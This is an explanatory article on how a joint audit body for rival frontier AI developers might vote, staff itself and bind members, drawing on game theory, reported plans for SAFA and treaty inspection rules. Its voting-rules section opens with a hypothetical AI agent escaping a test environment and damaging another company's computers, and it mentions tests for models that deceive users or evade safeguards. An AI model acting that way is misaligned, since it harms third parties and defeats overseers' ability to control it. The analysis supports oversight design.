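# Joint audit and governance bodies for rival frontier AI developers: voting rules, secretariats and binding decisions

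## Rival developers and the case for a joint audit body

A joint audit body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation in which competing developers agree on common safety standards and let auditors they all accept check whether each member meets them. Its members would be frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gone furthest in discussing such a body. A joint audit could examine a model, the safeguards around it, or the company's conduct. For example, auditors could test whether a model can help an attacker break into a computer network, or review how a company handled an accident.

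As of early December 2026, no association of rival AI developers appears to have had the power to make a member submit to an audit. Companies do bring in outside evaluators individually. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give such evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The six companies behind a voluntary White House accord are to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to the White House, as reported in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). But a company that picks and pays its own auditor can also replace it, and its rivals have no say in what the auditor examines. In a joint audit, all members share the same rules and auditors, and one member's doubts about another may be enough to start an examination.

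### Why a developer might wait for its rivals

The burden of an audit falls mainly on the member being audited. Its engineers spend time answering the auditors' questions, outsiders see its technical secrets, and testing may delay a release. A bad finding can force the company to retrain a model or withhold it. But if an audit prevents a serious accident, every developer avoids the public anger and hurried legislation that would have followed, including developers that were never audited. All would gain if all contributed, yet each has a reason to leave the contributing to others, which economists call a collective-action problem.

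The table reduces the problem to two developers, A and B, which each accept or refuse joint audits. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and relative size matter. T is a developer's payoff when it refuses and its rival accepts.

| | B accepts audits | B refuses audits |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts audits | 3, 3 | 0, T |
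| A refuses audits | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that T is 4, because a developer that skips the audit can ship early and take its rival's customers. A then does better by refusing, whether B accepts (4 against 3) or refuses (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both refuse and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both accepted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to accept is unreliable because each side has a reason to break it when the audit falls due.

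Now suppose that T is 2. Each developer still gains something from a lone refusal, but less than it gains when both are under audit, perhaps because its managers think an unchecked race would endanger them too. A's best reply is then to accept if B accepts and to refuse if B refuses. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Mutual acceptance is stable once both sides reach it, and so is mutual refusal. If A puts the probability that B will accept at p, the average payoff to A is 3p from accepting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from refusing. Accepting is better only when p exceeds one half, so a developer that sincerely wants restraint may still refuse if it doubts that its rival will accept. For any T between 1 and 3 the threshold is 1/(4 − T), which is two-thirds at T = 2.5 and approaches certainty as T nears 3.

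A joint body could change several of these numbers. A penalty of 2 for refusing an audit that one's rival has accepted would cut T from 4 to 2 and turn the dilemma into an assurance problem. Audits that each side can observe raise p. Good protection for trade secrets raises the payoff to a developer that accepts alone, which is currently 0. If that payoff rises to 0.5 while T is 2, the value of p above which accepting is the better choice falls from one half to one third.

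Repetition can also favor accepting, even at T = 4. If the same two developers face the choice at every release, and each will refuse permanently once the other has refused, then accepting is the better choice as long as each values the next round at more than a third of the present one. That result depends on refusals being detected and on later rounds still mattering to both developers. A company that expects the first developer of a very powerful system to keep its lead permanently will discount later rounds heavily.

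Assurance is harder with more players. Suppose that accepting benefits A only if every rival accepts, that T is 2, and that A thinks each rival is 80 per cent likely to accept, independently of the others. With two rivals, the chance that all accept is 64 per cent, which is enough for A to accept. With five, it is about 33 per cent, and A refuses. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because companies watch one another and one public acceptance may lead others to accept. Still, the calculation is a reason to start with a small group.

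The leaders of the real companies talk as if they were in the assurance game. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September 2026 for a slower pace of development, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all backed him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Three days later, Altman said he wanted the industry to coordinate so that it would have enough time to do the work safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. These statements are weak evidence, because a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to be restrained and would lose nothing by calling for it. Anthropic's decision to open itself to evaluators without waiting for the others is better evidence, because it places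 a burden on the company. It suggests that a company can tolerate going first when the audit consists of access, though this may not hold for an audit that could hold back a release.

Government action can also lower the payoff from mutual refusal. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. If developers without a common audit can expect more interventions like these, the payoff of 1 in the table's lower right cell falls. If it falls to 0.5, with T = 2 and the other numbers as printed, A needs to believe there is only a one-in-three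 chance that B will accept.

### Three design choices

How far a joint body can change the payoffs depends on its voting rule, its permanent staff and the legal force of its decisions.

Voting matters most when an audit is unwelcome. A routine audit needs no new vote because it follows a schedule or threshold that the members set in advance. A for-cause audit responds to a specific suspicion or incident, so someone has to decide whether the grounds are sufficient, and the target may well have a vote. In a body of six members with one vote each, a consensus rule lets the target block its own audit alone, because a decision passes only if no member formally objects. A qualified majority rule requires more than half of the votes but not all of them. If it requires two thirds, the request needs four votes, and the target needs two allies to defeat it. Under a reverse voting rule, the audit goes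 ahead unless a set share of the members votes to stop it. If that share is also two thirds, the target needs three allies.

The secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares, carries out and follows up the members' decisions. People who understand frontier models work mostly for the companies that build them, which makes secondment attractive. Under secondment, a member lends the body an employee, who keeps a career and often a salary with that member. The body gains expertise quickly, but a seconded auditor may hesitate to report findings that embarrass a future boss. The members must also decide how much power to delegate, meaning what the secretariat, or another independent organ, may do without a new decision by the members. If the secretariat could open for-cause audits itself, the voting rule would matter much less, because the members would not have to vote on opening them.

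A summit decision is a decision or declaration that the heads of the member governments or companies adopt. Some summit decisions are binding, but many express an intention. A decision of the body becomes an enforceable obligation in a member's own law, contracts or internal rules through a step called incorporation. Before that step, a member that walks away may lose little beyond some reputation, so the payoff from defecting (T) changes little.

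Self-regulatory organisations have answered these questions in various ways. They are industry-run bodies that make and enforce rules for their members, sometimes under a government supervisor. AI companies usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States.

### From a forum to a proposed regulator

The idea of a joint body predates the present talks. In 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators. They worried that the young field of AI risk evaluation had too narrow a range of evaluators, misdirected its effort and worked under perverse incentives. The consortium would also have helped coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed something dangerous.

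The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded that year, is a more modest body. It is a non-profit industry association, and its *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help information flow between industry, government, academia and civil society. Executive director Chris Meserole leads it under an operating board of representatives from the member companies, whose fees fund the work. Its listed tasks do not include auditing members. If the Forum gained the power to do so without changing its board, companies that might be audited next would decide on every audit.

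The Forum does have a usable rule for deciding who can join, which any successor will also need. For membership, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. This threshold rises as the technology improves, and the Forum deliberately set it below the level of the very best models of the day so that more companies could take part.

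In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much more ambitious design in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. He argued that it would need substantial funding to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. The body would write the test procedures and, where national security is at stake, run the tests with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. It would look for dangerous capabilities in cyber attack and biology, and for signs that a model deceives its users or tries to get around its safeguards.

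The system would cover a developer once one of its models crossed certain thresholds on benchmarks that the body would choose and update. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The frontier laboratories would have a say in the early tests, but in time the body should build its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. In a serious situation, the body might also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

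The voluntary stage leaves T in the payoff table unchanged and relies on each developer's confidence that the others will take part. In the mandatory stage, a developer that refuses loses access to the American market, which for most companies would push T far below 3. Hassabis expected the second stage to follow quickly once the tests worked. He told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, with a majority of independent board members, and that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed in broad terms. Amodei had by then called for something stricter, a government agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with power to block unsafe models. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, with more time for policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse'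 of AI technology* (2026).

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. This statement is the firmest public evidence of the plan. Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed the joint work in its own name. Hassabis came close on 12 September, when he answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by pointing to "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body", but his post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, supported a proposal and did not announce a joint project.

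The more specific claims come from unnamed sources in one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September). The sources said the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Many outlets repeated the story, but repetition does not make it more reliable. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, said The Next Web had not verified it.

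For the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarised the reported plan in Chinese. SAFA would have four main functions:

- supporting tests by outside evaluators before a developer releases a model;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how the laboratories should carry out safety commitments that they have already made voluntarily;
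- certifying independent audit organisations and individual auditors.

On this description, SAFA would decide who is fit to audit and what a developer must report, but it would not carry out audits itself. None of its four functions would clearly let it send auditors into a member that objected, and according to Stan, nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

The working group had begun discussing candidates. For chief executive, chair and similar posts, 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's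 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to ETV Bharat, the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but had not formally contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration. Christiano's two current roles show how hard it will be to find experts with no tie to a member.

The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, much as Hassabis had described it. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. According to Stan, the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government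 went any further. If this account is right, SAFA is a second choice for its founders, and it lacks the threat of losing the American market, which is the part of the July design that would have done most to lower T.

The working group had not settled how membership would work or who would take part. Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might reach them later if their models crossed its thresholds. The group also had not decided whether SAFA should test models in-house. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests to those CAISI runs. It was unclear how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. No published account seems to cover how the members would vote, and a for-cause audit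 would depend most on those voting rules.

By 4 December 2026 none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch. Other efforts went ahead, though none is a joint audit body. In October the British government's AI Security Institute offered to help with an industry-wide effort on best practice, but said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not seek to impose requirements. In November OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies signed a declaration agreeing to allow some independent testing of their models. Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promise, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of a set of AI principles at Buckingham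 Palace. The National reported that the drafters did not intend the principles to shape future regulation.

### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, attacked the project on 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed it. He accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not object to safety rules as such, but wrote, in a passage that CNA quotes, that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

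A joint body could do what Gomez fears in two ways. It could set requirements that a company with billions in revenue can easily meet but a smaller one cannot, such as a large testing department or a month's wait before each release. It could also give competitors a place to agree to hold back their products. From a customer's point of view, mutual restraint, scored at 3 for each side in the payoff table, is an agreement among rivals to supply less or to supply it later. Competition law does not automatically excuse such an agreement, even if the motive is excellent.

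The companies do not seem to have answered Gomez point by point. Two days after the accusation, Altman argued that coordination provides more time and that any hint that some developers might not behave well alarms the public. The closest thing to a reply is in the July essay, which predates the accusation. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier threshold, including those of start-ups and universities, and would admit any organisation whose models reach it. He also wanted representatives of open-source developers on the board.

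These provisions address the first danger reasonably well, since a small company would face no burden until it had a model that rivalled the leaders'. They do less to address Gomez's question about who writes the rules. The body sets the threshold, and the existing laboratories would help shape the first tests, so a company that reached the frontier in 2028 would face rules its competitors had helped to write. In Hassabis's July plan, a federal supervisor and a largely independent board would guard against abuse. The reply is weaker as a defence of SAFA, the September plan, which has no federal supervisor, as The Information's sources describe it, and whose board's make-up is unknown. According to 李, some in the industry share the worry about SAFA, and particularly fear that developers of open models would have little part in setting its standards.

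Other critics expect the opposite problem, that a joint body would be too lenient with its own members. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that federal rules should draw on the laboratories' expertise, but insists that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It points out that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year, and wants mandatory standards set by government. In Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself*, David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, expressed similar doubts about letting the laboratories police themselves. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical still, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes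 create a new institution mainly to show that they have responded to public concern.

A body could have both failings at once by being strict about entry and lax about inspection. Independent rule-makers would help with either, which is why the make-up of the board and the secretariat matters so much to outsiders. Broader membership would help answer the charge of exclusion. Cohere signed the November declaration on independent testing alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that it might join a body it had helped shape. But each new member adds a rival whose acceptance the others must be able to count on, and Meta, whose chief executive rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, may not join.

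## Voting rules and who can block an audit

Suppose an AI agent run by developer A breaks out of a test environment and damages another company's computers. A reports a minor fault. Developer B has seen traces suggesting that A's safeguards had been failing for weeks, and wants the joint body to send in auditors. This would be a for-cause audit, so B has to get its request past the other members, including A.

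### From request to decision

The body's rules must first settle who may request an audit. They can give that right to every member, to the secretariat, or to outsiders such as a company that suffered damage. They can also weaken the right by requiring members to vote on whether to consider the request. Under the African Union's Constitutive Act, for example, any member state may ask for an extraordinary summit, but the summit meets only if two-thirds of the members approve. Whoever requests an audit should have to state the facts and name the rule that the target may have broken. Otherwise the voters cannot judge the suspicion, and the auditors have no limit on where they may look.

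In a body run by its members, a developer's competitors vote on whether to audit it. They understand the technology, but they gain if the developer's release is delayed, and they may also fear that voting for an audit will expose them to one later. Independent board members have less at stake either way, which is one reason FINRA gives board seats to people from outside the industry.

A may also have a vote. Under consensus, that vote is a veto. Under a two-thirds rule in a body of six, B needs four votes whether or not A takes part, because two-thirds of five is more than three. Under a simple majority, excluding A lowers the number of votes B needs from four to three.

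The rules must also cover the case where the members reach no decision. Under an ordinary voting rule, the request then lapses, so a member that abstains or stays away helps the developer facing the audit. Under a reverse voting rule, the audit goes ahead, so the same abstention or absence helps the developer that requested it. Both rules need a deadline. If the chair can postpone the vote indefinitely, the developer facing the audit can block it without allies and gains time to delete records.

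### Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They concluded that the best rule minimizes the sum of two costs. External costs are what a member expects to suffer from decisions that others take against its will. They fall as the required number rises and reach zero under unanimity, because each member can then block any decision that would hurt it. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise with the required number, steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few members knows that the group cannot act without it and can hold out for a concession.

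In an invented example with six members, the decision costs are 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as the required number of votes rises from one to six, and the external costs are 15, 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. The totals are 16, 11, 8, 7, 9 and 16, so the best threshold is four votes. If audits exposed so many trade secrets that the external costs tripled, the best threshold would be five. If good protection for secrets halved the external costs, it would be three. A body that can keep its members' secrets can therefore let fewer members order an audit.

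Buchanan and Tullock concluded that no single threshold suits every kind of decision, and that members can agree unanimously at the founding to let smaller majorities decide later. Agreement is easier then because nobody knows who will be the first target.

Their framework has a gap when applied to audits. Unanimity is safe for each member under it because it includes only the harm from what the group does, but members are also harmed when the group fails to inspect a dangerous model. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that someone equally worried about the group acting against their wishes and about it failing to act on them should prefer a simple majority. Unanimity appeals mainly to a member that considers an unwanted audit of itself much worse than a missed audit of another member.

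### Six members and one request

In the earlier example of a six-member body, the target always objects to an audit. Each of the other five members independently supports a well-founded audit with probability 0.8 and otherwise votes against it. Under consensus, the probability of an audit is 0 because the target objects. Under unanimity without the target, all five must agree, so the probability is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328.

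Suppose a body has six members, the target of a proposed audit votes against it, and each of the other five independently supports it with probability 0.8. If the audit needs four votes out of six, at least four of those five must support it, which happens with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 0.737. A reverse rule, under which the audit goes ahead unless five of the six vote to stop it, is far more permissive. The target then needs four allies, so the audit fails only if at most one of the other five supports it. That happens with probability 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.007, so the audit goes ahead with probability 0.993.

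The table repeats the calculation for a request that most members think is unfounded, where each of the five supports the audit with probability 0.3.

| Rule | Supporters needed among the other five | Well-founded audit goes ahead | Audit most think unfounded goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all six | Target can block alone | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity without the target | 5 | 0.328 | 0.002 |
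| Four of six must approve | 4 | 0.737 | 0.031 |
| Four of six needed to stop it | 3 | 0.942 | 0.163 |
| Five of six needed to stop it | 2 | 0.993 | 0.472 |
| Any one other member can order it | 1 | Over 0.999 | 0.832 |

When everyone votes yes or no, a reverse rule is equivalent to a lower approval threshold. Requiring four of six members to vote to stop an audit has the same effect as letting three of the five other members approve it. The two rules can give different results when members abstain, miss the meeting or run out of time.

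The best row depends on how bad it is to miss a warranted audit compared with carrying out an unwarranted one. Suppose that half of all requests are well-founded. Lowering the number of supporters required from four to three raises the chance of a warranted audit by 0.205 and that of an unwarranted one by 0.132, so the change is worthwhile if a missed audit is at least 0.65 times as bad as a needless one. Lowering it again, from three to two, raises the chance of a warranted audit by only 0.051 and that of an unwarranted one by 0.309, which is worthwhile only if a missed audit is about six times as bad. For ordinary compliance questions, three supporters out of five looks like a good rule. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio could easily exceed six, and the stricter reverse rule would be justified.

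The three companies behind SAFA would have fewer options, because only two members can judge the third. If both must agree, a well-founded audit goes ahead with probability 0.64 and a doubtful one with probability 0.09. If either can order it, the probabilities rise to 0.96 and 0.51. A single rival can therefore block an audit under the first rule or order one under the second, which is a practical reason to add independent voters while the body is still small.

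### Harassment, allies and votes that move together

Under the reverse rule, which needs five of six companies to stop an audit, two companies acting together can have any competitor audited whenever they like. An unfounded request has a 0.472 chance of leading to an audit under this rule. If each of the five rivals made two such requests a year, the target would face about 4.7 needless audits, compared with 1.6 if an audit needed three supporters and 0.3 if it needed four. A company might accept one needless audit a year as a condition of membership, but five would tie up the engineers whose work the rivals want to slow down.

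Raising the threshold blocks good requests as well as abusive ones. The body could instead limit how many requests a member can make in a year, charge a member for an abusive request, or suspend its right to make more. Each measure would discourage harassment with little effect on honest requests. Limiting the audit to the stated suspicion would also help, because a rival gains less from an audit that occupies two engineers for a week than from one that stops a release.

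Allies distort the outcome in the other direction. If one of the five other members always protects the target, the chance of a well-founded audit under the four-of-six rule falls from 0.737 to 0.410. With two such allies it is zero, however strong the evidence. Under the reverse rule, which needs five of six votes to stop an audit, the chance is still 0.973 with one ally and 0.896 with two. Companies have many reasons to protect one another. One may sell computing power to the other or own shares in it, or both may have similar weaknesses that they don't want examined.

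All these calculations assume that the five vote independently, but they probably would not, because they would read the same evidence, hear the same rumours and worry about the same precedent. In the extreme case, all five always vote the same way, in favour with probability 0.8. The audit then goes ahead with probability 0.8 under unanimity without the target, the four-of-six rule and both reverse rules. Unanimity looks much better than before and the reverse rule somewhat worse. For the doubtful request, the probability is 0.3 under all of these rules, so the four-of-six rule lets through nearly ten times as many unfounded audits as the table shows.

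Real votes would be partly correlated, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even with correlation, a target with a veto can block any audit of itself, and a fixed group of allies can keep the vote below a high threshold even when all the neutral members support the audit.

### How regional organisations vote

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has the rule closest to a pure veto. Article 20 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) bases decisions on consultation and consensus. If members cannot reach consensus, the summit of national leaders may decide how to make the decision. Serious breaches of the charter also go to the summit. But the article does not exclude the accused state or give the summit a different voting rule. As the article is written, a member that blocks a finding against itself at a lower level can also block the choice of another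 method at the summit.

Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter allows flexible participation, including a formula called ASEAN Minus X, under which some members go ahead with a commitment and others join later. ASEAN can use the formula only to implement economic commitments, and only if there is a consensus to do so. The formula works for a tariff cut, where the willing members benefit even if one stays out, but it would not help with a for-cause audit, because the unwilling member is the one the others want to examine.

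Bodies that decide by consensus can sometimes exclude a member's representative over that member's objection. In October 2021 ASEAN's foreign ministers discussed whether Myanmar's military ruler should attend the coming summit. They found no consensus for a political representative of Myanmar to attend, so ASEAN excluded him despite Myanmar's objection. The ministers had treated his attendance, rather than his exclusion, as the decision that needed consensus, so Myanmar could not block the exclusion by objecting. A joint audit body could adopt a similar rule, for instance by requiring all members to agree before a company under suspicion can keep its safety certificate.

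The African Union also starts from consensus, but if that fails, its assembly of leaders or its council of ministers can decide by a two-thirds vote of all member states, not just those present. With 55 members, a decision takes 37 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The assembly can meet only if two-thirds of the members are present, and at that minimum of 37, every state present would have to agree.

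A fallback vote can change the negotiation even if members rarely use it. A lone objector that knows it would lose a vote has a reason to bargain over the scope of an audit, whereas under pure consensus it can simply refuse. The African Union also lets a simple majority decide procedural matters, including whether a matter is procedural. If an audit body copied this clause, a majority could call an audit "procedural" to avoid the two-thirds requirement, so the body should list in advance which decisions fall under which rule.

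Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, a qualified majority in the Council, where national ministers vote, normally requires 55 per cent of the member states (currently at least 15 of the 27), representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking group must include at least four states, so that three large ones cannot block a decision on their own.

AI companies might want a similar formula based on revenue or computing power, with the largest developers carrying more weight. Suppose six members hold 30, 25, 20, 12, 8 and 5 per cent of their combined computing power, and an audit needs votes from members holding 65 per cent. If the largest member is the target, it can block the audit with the help of the member holding 8 per cent. The companies most able to build a dangerous model would then be the hardest to inspect. Requiring at least four members to form a blocking group,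 as the EU does, would fix this, but would also make small members' votes more valuable to both sides.

### Article 7 and the protection of allies

Article 7 of the same treaty deals with member states that breach the EU's basic values, and is the nearest the EU has to a for-cause procedure against a member. The Council can find by a four-fifths majority that there is a clear risk of a serious breach. The European Council, made up of national leaders, can find that a serious and persistent breach exists, but only by unanimity. The Council can then vote by qualified majority to suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote. The accused state does not vote at any stage.

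Excluding the accused state from the vote stops it from blocking a finding against itself, but every other state still has a veto at the second step. Even if each of 26 governments were 95 per cent likely to support a finding, and decided independently, the chance of unanimity would be only about 26 per cent. Two governments that expect to be accused can lower that chance further by each promising to veto any finding against the other.

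Poland and Hungary backed each other when both faced possible EU sanctions. The European Commission began proceedings against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began them against Hungary in 2018. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, promised to block sanctions on Poland, and Poland's government did the same for Hungary. After Polish voters replaced that government, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would oppose punishing Hungary. According to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), these are the only two such cases in the EU's history, and neither reached the sanctions stage.

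The unanimity rule explains only part of this. The Council held regular hearings on Hungary but never voted, because the first step needed the support of four-fifths of the states and that support was missing, as Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt* explains. With Hungary excluded, this meant 21 of 26 votes. Some governments may have seen no point in winning the first vote when an ally of Hungary would block the next, but others probably disliked the precedent or did not want a quarrel.

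The EU's suspension of funding for Hungary is a better test of the threshold. In December 2022, the Council suspended about €6.3 billion over risks to the EU budget, under a separate regulation that requires only a qualified majority. Many of the governments that had never brought the Article 7 case against Hungary to a vote were willing to act under this lower threshold. The comparison is imperfect because withholding money is a milder step than removing a state's vote, and the budget rules set more specific conditions. But it is fairly strong evidence that a high threshold had been holding back governments that were willing to act.

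The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested in 2016 that the EU should act against Poland and Hungary together, so that neither could vote on the other's case. In an audit body, excluding every member under suspicion would stop two members from protecting each other, but it would also give rivals a reason to accuse two companies at once to remove both votes. A safer rule would exclude a second member only if the secretariat or an independent panel had already found the case against it credible.

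An audit body also needs a rule for ending audits. Hungary has a new government, and Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) reported in September that the European Parliament was moving to close the Article 7 procedure against the country. The Commission cannot close it alone, as its justice commissioner pointed out in Європейська правда's *У Єврокомісії нагадали, що не можуть самі зняти процедуру проти Угорщини* (2026). Either the Parliament must end it or the Council must finish its own discussions. LB.ua puts the Parliament's threshold at two-thirds, or 480 of 719 members. An open audit could frighten a frontier developer's customers for as long as it lasted, so the authorisation should carry an end date, after which auditors need fresh approval to continue.

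### Two treaty rules for inspections on suspicion

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a for-cause inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. Article IX allows any state party to request a challenge inspection of a site in another. The 41-member council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them decline to stop it.

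The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes the opposite approach. A state that suspects a secret nuclear test may request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote in favour within 96 hours. Twenty-two members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. But once an inspection has begun and the team has sent in its progress report, the work continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests.

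| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes that decide | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to start it |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Inspections so far | None | None |

Neither rule has been tested in practice. The chemical convention has been in force since 1997, but no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection. The test-ban treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its inspectors have only carried out exercises.

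The lack of challenge requests under the chemical convention is the more useful of the two records, because states could have used the procedure. Several governments have publicly accused others of keeping chemical weapons, but they have preferred consultations and other investigations. A challenge might reveal an intelligence source, provoke a counter-request, or find nothing and embarrass the accuser. If B would bring only one well-founded suspicion in twenty to a vote, a reverse rule that lets 99 per cent of requests through would yield an audit in about 5 per cent of cases. The threat of inspection under the convention may have deterred cheating, but the absence of requests does not show that it did.

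The World Trade Organization (WTO) regularly uses a reverse rule. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adoption needed consensus. WTO members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. Governments have since brought more than 600 disputes. However, the WTO still requires consensus to appoint the judges of its appeal body. The United States blocked new appointments, and the body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. A company that had lost its veto over audits could similarly stall them if it kept a veto over auditors or their budget.

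### The veto in the draft superintelligence agreement

A recent proposal shows how easily a veto can return to an otherwise strict scheme. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which states would stop developing AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers such systems a threat to human survival. Their draft creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body that runs the checks.

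Any party to the treaty may request a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus. The draft does not bar council members from taking part in decisions about themselves, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. If the council approves an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours, but it has a say in the choice of inspectors. A state can host at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

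Scher and colleagues describe their challenge inspections as modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote every state's right to request one. But they did not adopt the voting rule that protects this right. Under the convention, an accused state can stop an inspection only if 31 other states vote to stop it, whereas under their draft a council member can stop one alone.

Their argument for the veto is that the treaty most needs the United States and China to take part, and neither would be likely to accept a body that could overrule it on national security. Besides challenge inspections, the draft relies on both countries' own intelligence services and on inspectors already at the computing sites. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side could block them.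 Larger runs would be illegal.

A veto has a very different effect in this second setting, because deadlock stops the training. If a country blocked an inspection of a suspicious site, the other side's inspectors could withhold approval for its next training run. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defends a veto that also works as a restraint, giving institutions a protected right to stop the transfer or deployment of AI research when they see a credible risk of military misuse. This kind of veto can also be abused, but it does not help anyone hide what they are doing.

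The approval rule protects mainly against misconduct at declared sites. Challenge inspections are for undeclared sites, where no foreign inspector is present to refuse anything, and the veto is a serious weakness there. Because the council has only two members, excluding the target from the vote would let each country inspect the other on demand. New START, the nuclear arms treaty of 2010, similarly gave the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year on each other's territory without a vote. The draft's limit of 20 inspections could protect against harassment in the same way, and the drafters could then drop the veto.

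### The case for consensus

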